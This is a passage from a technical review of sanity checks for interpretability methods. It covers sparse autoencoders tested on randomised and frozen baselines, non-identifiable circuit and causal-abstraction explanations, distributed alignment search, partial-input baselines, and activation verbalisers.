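| Version | What the experimenters did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Used the model as published |
| Randomised | Replaced all parameters with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
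| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Untrained | Used the parameters from before training |
| Noise control | Kept the trained model but gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred |

The TopK SAEs had 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write and test the descriptions. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low on the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

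The noise control helps to show that the score measures whether a latent's activity follows the text in a way that someone can describe, which can be true with or without training. In a randomised model, a word still has the same embedding every time it occurs. A latent can therefore be active only on "tasks", and a description that mentions tasks will predict its activity well. Fresh noise breaks the link between words and activations, and the score collapses.

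The latents that Heap and colleagues printed from the random versions mostly fit this account. One is active on "small", another on "papers", and another on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. To measure this dependence on single words, they calculated the entropy of each latent's activity, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely over tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes). The efficient version of the randomisation test applies the same measure to saliency maps. A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, so latents in deeper layers depended less on particular words, but it stayed low in the randomised models.

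Entropy alone can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control also had high entropy. Its latents were active on unrelated words. Heap and colleagues plotted both measures for each latent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and only the trained version had latents that were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The average score obscures these latents because it also includes the many that respond to one word.

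The interpretability score was also a poor guide to SAE quality. On a billion-parameter model, the experimenters trained very small SAEs with four active latents and twice as many latents as dimensions. These were clearly worse at reconstruction than the full-sized SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

### What a random network contains

Whether these results count against SAEs depends partly on whether a random network has real structure for them to find. Text is already sparse, since any one passage leaves out most words and topics. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x=Fs$, where the columns of $F$ are concept directions and $s$ is a list with few nonzero entries. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

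$$Wx=(WF)\,s.$$

The directions have changed from $F$ to $WF$, but the sparse list $s$ is the same, so an SAE might still recover it.

This derivation covers only matrix multiplication, so Heap and colleagues used simulations to study networks that also contain ReLUs. They generated sparse data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, SAEs needed far less activity to explain the same share of variance in the sparse data as in the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, apparently because the network had made the noise easier to represent sparsely. A random network may therefore both preserve existing sparse structure and create new sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

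A "tasks" latent that an SAE finds in a random network reflects something real in the activations, but training didn't put it there. The same is true of the traces of a film review's mood that survive in a random network. Even in a trained model, finding a latent for a concept doesn't show that the model uses it, and probes have the same limitation. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The commenter also reported that several interpretability researchers, including two of SAEBench's authors, accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

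### Comparisons that favour trained models

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model, before and after the model's own training. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on most scores that use labelled concepts, especially sparse probing, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues used detection instead of fuzzing, which they suggest may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also tried detection and found a similar overlap.

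Some of the advantage in sparse probing comes from the language model, not the SAE. An ordinary probe with access to all the activations was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so there was less to find in the untrained model. More tellingly, the untrained model's SAEs did no better than a probe on individual units of the model, and sometimes did worse, so they added nothing useful for this task.

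Two other scores gave conflicting results. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses. The experimenter deletes latents related to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies the profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one class and checks whether the classifier for that class loses accuracy while the others don't. SCR was higher for the trained model, but TPP was higher for the untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the TPP result, because classifiers on the untrained model start with lower accuracy and TPP measures changes from that starting point.

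Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained and random models were easier to tell apart. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer language models, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. In the other study, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the data the way an unusual word is. Such a concept also depends on the whole position, not a single move, so a network has to compute it rather than just pass it along.

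### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They tested three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every direction $d_j$ stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
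- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

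| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability. They conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the summary uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

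A baseline is a stricter test if it randomises the part of the SAE that a score depends on. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines. The frozen decoder baseline still has a trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 isn't that of a fully random SAE. The frozen encoder baseline is a stricter null model for both metrics. If chance on probing is 0.5, the frozen encoder keeps about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance, compared with 87% for the frozen decoder. On interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

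In causal editing, the decoder writes the change back into the model, so the frozen decoder is the natural comparison. It scored 0.55, not far above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing, and clearly below the trained SAE's 0.72.

These stricter comparisons don't explain why an encoder trained to work with random directions has single latents that track professions or languages almost as well as a normal SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. The baseline also used some information about the model. The experimenters drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so they tended to point where the activations vary most.

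The soft-frozen decoder's score on causal editing is the most surprising result, since it equals the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given concept's direction lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a good deal of freedom. If $r$ is the random starting direction, training can move it to

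$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. If $u$ is a concept's direction, then $d$ has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can't match a concept exactly, but it can learn a strong approximation.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues take this stability as further evidence that the scores don't require learned directions. But even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a learned direction, and completely frozen directions score only about 0.55. A small amount of learning may be enough to produce most of the score.

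Many of the gaps are also too large to be due to chance. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiments on another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, and compared each frozen SAE with the trained one. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. If no gap in probing or editing were real, 60 tests at the 5% level would give about three significant results, not 41. The remaining 19 comparisons don't show that the scores are equal, because each SAE had only three runs.

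The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 was not significant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated a similar SAE five times on the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed. He estimated that two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.035 on one-latent probing before anyone can trust the difference.

Causal editing was much less informative on the other two sets of activations. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. Scores this close to 0.5 could mean that the edits had almost no effect, in which case the similar scores of trained and frozen SAEs are little evidence about the quality of either.

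### Recovering known directions

In artificial data, unlike in real data, the correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and 20 active at a time, so that the settings matched the data.

In the simple version, all the directions were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the directions could be recovered from this data, so the data doesn't explain why the other three designs failed.

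In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the directions. That would be a serious problem for someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept.

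The simple version is stronger evidence against explained variance, because common directions can't account for the high score there. With 3,200 directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, many different sets can rebuild the data fairly well. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show which set is the true one, which is another case of non-identifiability.

TopK succeeded on artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the earlier success was due to the simplified setting. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument that the scores can't show whether an SAE has learned real features, since similar scores would then not be evidence that TopK failed to learn them.

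The directions in this experiment also occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together or depend on one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some directions are correlated, and some can occur only when a more general one does, as the concept "golden retriever" would occur only with "dog". The benchmark scores each latent by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present). The best sparse autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with labels reached 0.97.

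Korznikov and colleagues ran the same test on their own four SAEs. TopK again recovered the directions best, and Matryoshka came last. Since Matryoshka came first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training settings may matter as much as design.

### Whether the fault lies in the SAE or the score

Heap and colleagues first gave their paper a title about SAEs interpreting random transformers, and later changed it to one about the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. If a trained SAE and a frozen one get the same score, either the trained SAE learned nothing more or the score doesn't capture what it learned. Random baselines can't distinguish between these explanations.

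The artificial data show that SAEs are at least partly at fault, because they miss many concepts that are directions by construction. A common defence of SAEs, that language models may not store concepts as directions at all, can't explain these failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs' designs and training. However, their SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 directions, which encourages a latent to mix several concepts. They chose this deliberately because they expect real language models to contain more concepts than any SAE has latents.

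Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, used the same artificial data to test the scores. He trained 35 SAEs, calculated how closely their directions matched the true ones, and checked whether the scores ranked the SAEs in the same order. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent. For concepts too rare for the SAEs to represent, which he used as a negative control, the correlations were between −0.41 and 0.23.

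SCR and TPP measured SAE quality poorly. At its standard setting, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when 500 latents were deleted at a time, as if the SAEs were getting worse. TPP's higher score for the untrained model in SAEBench may therefore be a fault of the metric, and SCR's higher score for the trained model deserves less weight than the sparse probing result.

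Even sparse probing can fail to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones when scores are near the maximum. When the classifier could use 16 latents, it identified single concepts with more than 99% accuracy for nearly all the trained SAEs, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five gave the most reliable score in Chanin's audit, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly.

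Chanin could not test automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because artificial directions have no meaning to describe in words and there is no language model to edit, so random baselines are especially useful for these scores. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE, repeating the runs with different seeds, and reporting the gap for each score separately. The gap from the frozen encoder matters most for showing that an SAE's latents have learned when to be active, while the frozen decoder is the more relevant comparison for claims about the directions the SAE uses to edit a model.

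## Circuit and causal-abstraction methods applied to random networks

To test whether a network uses a concept that a probe or a sparse autoencoder has found in its activations, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, the new value comes from another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher records one component's activations for the first sentence and inserts them while the model processes the second. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

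Researchers can find a mechanism that a network doesn't have, even when they test for it by intervening on the network. A mechanism that doesn't exist should have no effects, but the researcher chooses what to change and what counts as success, and either choice can lead to a false finding.

### Two routes to the same output

A circuit is a part of a network, made up of some of its units and connections, that contains at least one path from input to output. Researchers look for small circuits that are responsible for a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, score a circuit $S$ by how often it disagrees with the whole network $g$ on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

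$$\text{error}(S)=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[S(x_i)=g(x_i)].$$

A circuit with a low error is faithful. Researchers often also want it to be minimal, with no parts that it could do without.

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how both standards can fail in a network with two internal units. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either unit alone is therefore enough to make the output match the input. To test a circuit, the researcher fixes the units outside it at 0.

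| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three of the circuits match the network perfectly. Minimality excludes the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description, and leaves the other two tied. Any other preference that treats A and B alike also leaves those two tied, because swapping A and B doesn't change the network. Setting one unit at a time leaves only the circuit with both units. When $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

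The paper calls this overdetermination because several causes are each sufficient for the effect. Further interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that match every result. But in a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

Statistical tests don't remove the ambiguity. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) added hypothesis tests to criteria such as faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the closest precedent for its own comparison with randomised networks. A test of faithfulness can show that a circuit's success is unlikely to be due to chance, but in the example, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B would both pass because neither makes errors.

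### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm instead of a part of the network. Under this approach, the network implements the algorithm if the two respond the same way to matching interventions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and keeps a separate variable for whether to carry a one. It carries a one for 27 + 64, which gives 91, and carries nothing for 18 + 11. Running the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 inserted gives 81.

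An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. The researcher takes the activations that supposedly store the carry from the second sum, the source, and inserts them while the network works on the first, the base. If the network also outputs 81, the swap counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

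The researcher still has to find where the network stores the carry. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that swapping individual units assumes that a variable has its own units, whereas networks often spread information across many. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in activation space. It leaves the network's parameters fixed and trains a rotation of the axes so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

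$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(v^\top h_{\text{source}}-v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

Suppose two units store a variable as their sum, with activations (1, 3) for the base and (5, 1) for the source. Swapping only the first unit gives (5, 3), whose sum of 8 matches neither input's sum. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (2, 4). The sum is then 6, as in the source, while the difference between the units is still −2, as in the base.

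Some researchers take a high IIA as proof that the network implements the hypothesis. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, states that a high IIA means the network implements it faithfully.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In the two-unit example, interchange interventions identified the right circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested whether these interventions do so in general, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in both directions.

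Starting from circuits, they found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates. Both fitted the network with an IIA of 1 in at least one place, and there were 159 such places in total.

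The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

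These counts include some explanations that hardly differ. In an example from the appendix, two of the four algorithms that fit are "A or B, but not both A and B" and "neither both A and B nor neither of them". They use the same units, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed. Two binary inputs also have only four combinations, so a circuit can fairly easily get them all right. To partly address this, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear there should show why.

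Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters is also debatable. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that helps to predict or control the network, and physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

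Here, many incompatible readings of the same network all meet the standard. This differs from the fault that the 2018 experiments found in guided backpropagation, whose reading stayed the same when the network changed. Similarly, the thermometers in a house may all work but give different temperatures because the rooms differ, so a request for the temperature has to specify a room.

Randomising the parameters tests only whether a method ignores its target. A method could find nothing in any random network and still return a different one of the 159 mappings each time it runs on the trained network. A method that ignores its target needs repair or replacement. If several explanations fit, the researcher can try further interventions or accept fewer kinds of explanation. If more than one still fits, the researcher should report them all.

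### Any algorithm in any network

IIA can also ignore its target, if the search is flexible enough. DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. It allows any alignment map, meaning any reversible function that re-expresses the activations as a new list of numbers before the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

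- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations preserve the identity of the input, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. Every output is reachable, so the map can then supply an activation that makes the network give that output. Since the map itself computes the answer, the IIA is perfect whether or not the network does anything similar to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

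The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence for random networks is experimental. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks as the maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, although none of them could do the task. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models.

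On a simpler task, judging whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither, a random network reached more than 80%. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored the variables there in a usable form, but with flexible maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. For an algorithm that copies the first item before comparing anything, however, IIA stayed around 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps were still too small.

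Sutter and colleagues themselves give the main reply, which is that researchers should restrict the maps. When the maps were limited to rotations, IIA on the names task came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. A high score is then evidence about the network, provided that the network stores the variable along a direction. If it stores some variables in a more complicated way, rotations will miss them. Researchers have not agreed on how much more flexibility to allow, and they had the same argument about probes.

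Testing on new data is another safeguard. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained none of the names used in training. They had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a variable for the order of the names.

### Directions that only work together

Neither protection is complete. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a single direction can change the output as intended by creating a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, and the output is twice the second plus the third:

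$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also contains $x$, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Patching either the first or the second unit alone does not change the output.

Suppose that the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced $x$ with 5. The patch transfers the difference between the inputs from the unread unit to the dormant one.

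Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a version of the names task. An earlier analysis had found that the model's eighth MLP layer contributed little to this behaviour. Yet patching along a direction that DAS found in that layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no influence on anything later in the model. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions should have made no difference, but it cut the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

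They then replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Because the weights were random, the layer could not have learned this effect.

DAS did better on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually favoured the wrong name. After a similar removal, the reduction was 127.5%. Later components have to read from this stream, so a patch there has fewer ways to bypass the real mechanism. DAS can therefore find the real mechanism, but IIA alone doesn't show whether it has.

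Wu and others disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to Sutter and colleagues (2026), they argued that a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so using those dimensions doesn't make an explanation wrong. Wu and others also argued, according to Méloux and colleagues, that the directions found by DAS still let researchers predict and control the model.

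Makelov and colleagues concede something similar about their own small example, where rotating the hidden layer can swap the misleading direction and the real one without changing the function the network computes. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a hidden copy of the message. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since a direction that successfully controls the output may still fail to show how the model normally arrives at its answer.

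*Parasite Features* generalizes the objection. It proves that a reversible linear map can join any direction that separates the inputs by some feature to any direction that steers the output, even if the model already uses both directions, as long as the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. The paper demonstrates this with an absurd rule, that a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but the researchers found a map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly changed the verb. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch or skew two of the rotated coordinates.

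Unlike that rule, the carry variable is a serious hypothesis. Rotations fail to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, while the slightly more flexible maps succeed. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the successful map used. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about 99.12% after deleting random dimensions. The model apparently adds without those two dimensions, though the researchers caution that language models can compensate for deleted parts. Their claim that such features are spurious also depends on when two directions in a network count as independent, which they acknowledge is hard to define.

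Plotting the swaps provided a further check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the two suspect features, the sentences lay in a neutral region between the outputs. They were separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other.

### Distributed alignment search on a randomised BERT

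The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applies the 2018 randomisation tests to DAS, using a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for negation and another for the relation between two key words, such as "dog" and "animal". DAS could swap up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in one layer. Three runs on the trained model reached IIAs between 0.872 and 0.952.

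With all of BERT's parameters randomised, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 0.36 and 0.39, below the 0.50 that the post gives as chance. On the trained model, IIA was close to 0.50 when the experimenter shuffled the expected outputs or replaced the two variables with random ones. The post concludes that distributed alignment search (DAS) passes these checks, which is good evidence that its rotations can't fit just anything.

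The fully random network may be an easy test, however. It scored 0.333 on the task, which is what a classifier gets on this measure by always giving the same answer when two answers are equally common. If the output hardly responds to the input, DAS may fail because no swap can change the output, whatever the activations contain. In the original work on DAS, IIA on a small random network rose from near chance to 0.64 as the researchers made the hidden layer much wider.

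In the cascade, randomising only the final classifier lowered IIA to 0.947. When the experimenter also randomised the top layer, the model's score on the task fell to the same 0.333, but IIA was still 0.682, and it was 0.699 with one more layer randomised. The layer where DAS made its swaps was still intact, so it presumably still held the information about negation and word meaning. DAS found swaps that often produced the right answers through random layers, even though the model could no longer do the task. IIA fell to 0.551 when the experimenter randomised the swap layer too.

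The author also notes that the incorrect algorithms in these tests were obviously wrong, and that plausible ones would be a harder test. The carry variable in Llama is such a case. Rotations did not find it, but a map with only slightly more freedom did.

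## Tests that withhold the information a tool is supposed to read

The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained could compute the expected outputs themselves, so a perfect score was weak evidence about the network. Language models that describe another network's activations in words could have the same problem, because they can often guess the right answer from what they learned in training. Researchers can check for this by removing the information the tool is supposed to read and asking the same questions again. If the score doesn't drop, success on those questions doesn't show that the tool read anything.

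### Half of a sentence pair

The design became well known through language benchmarks. In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Guessing is right about a third of the time, but the classifier was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, two popular datasets. It could predict the labels because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different words for each label. For contradictions, for example, they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping".

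A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, withheld either the question or the passage from reading-comprehension models, and the models often still did surprisingly well. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat always picking the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

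Models that reason before they answer can also choose correct answers without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that reasoning improved accuracy on the options alone about half the time. Judging by their written reasoning, the models sometimes inferred the missing question, so success without it doesn't always come from a crude shortcut. It can also mean that the model memorised the benchmark, which calls for different controls. By 2026, researchers were running the same comparison on interpretability tools, with a model that reads only the text as the baseline.

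A high partial-input score shows that the test is weak, but a model given the full input may still use the rest of it. In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger altered the premises in 600 examples and found that a model trained on data with this weakness could still take the premise into account.

A test with a low partial-input score can still have shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019). Suppose the label is "implies" exactly when the same rare word occurs in both sentences. Neither sentence alone reveals the label, but a classifier that sees both can get every answer right without understanding them, by checking for that word.

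### Verbalisers without activations

An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary language. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such tools reveal anything about the model under study (the subject model) that its input text doesn't already reveal. They call this privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

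The tests covered two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training when the verbaliser is a copy of the subject model. It takes the activation for a single token, inserts it while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the copy continue the text. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions from the activations of the whole input at one layer.

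The benchmark, which earlier papers on verbalisers had used, contains questions about facts such as the currency of the United States. The subject model reads a text that mentions the country, and the verbaliser gets the resulting activations and the question. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens. The table gives Llama 3's accuracy in each category and separate averages for Llama 3 and Ministral. Both models have eight billion parameters.

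| Question | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| **Average, Llama 3** | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| **Average, Ministral** | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

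On average, access to the activations did not improve results. Patchscopes came last even though its scoring was lenient. Li and colleagues inserted the activation into each layer of the copy in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the dozens of resulting outputs contained the answer.

The results behind the averages vary by subject. On Llama 3, LIT did significantly better than the text-only model on both questions about athletes. That may be because LIT trains the verbaliser to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary model can use up its 20 tokens before it answers. On Ministral, about three quarters of LIT's deficit comes from the constellations, where it scored 0.39 and the text-only model scored 0.67.

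These results count against the benchmark, because a verbaliser that read the activations perfectly and one that did not use them could both score 0.64. The subject model and the verbaliser are copies, so they store the same facts about currencies and athletes. Li and colleagues accept that such a benchmark can still show whether information about the input is lost as it passes through the network.

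### Recovering the text from the activations

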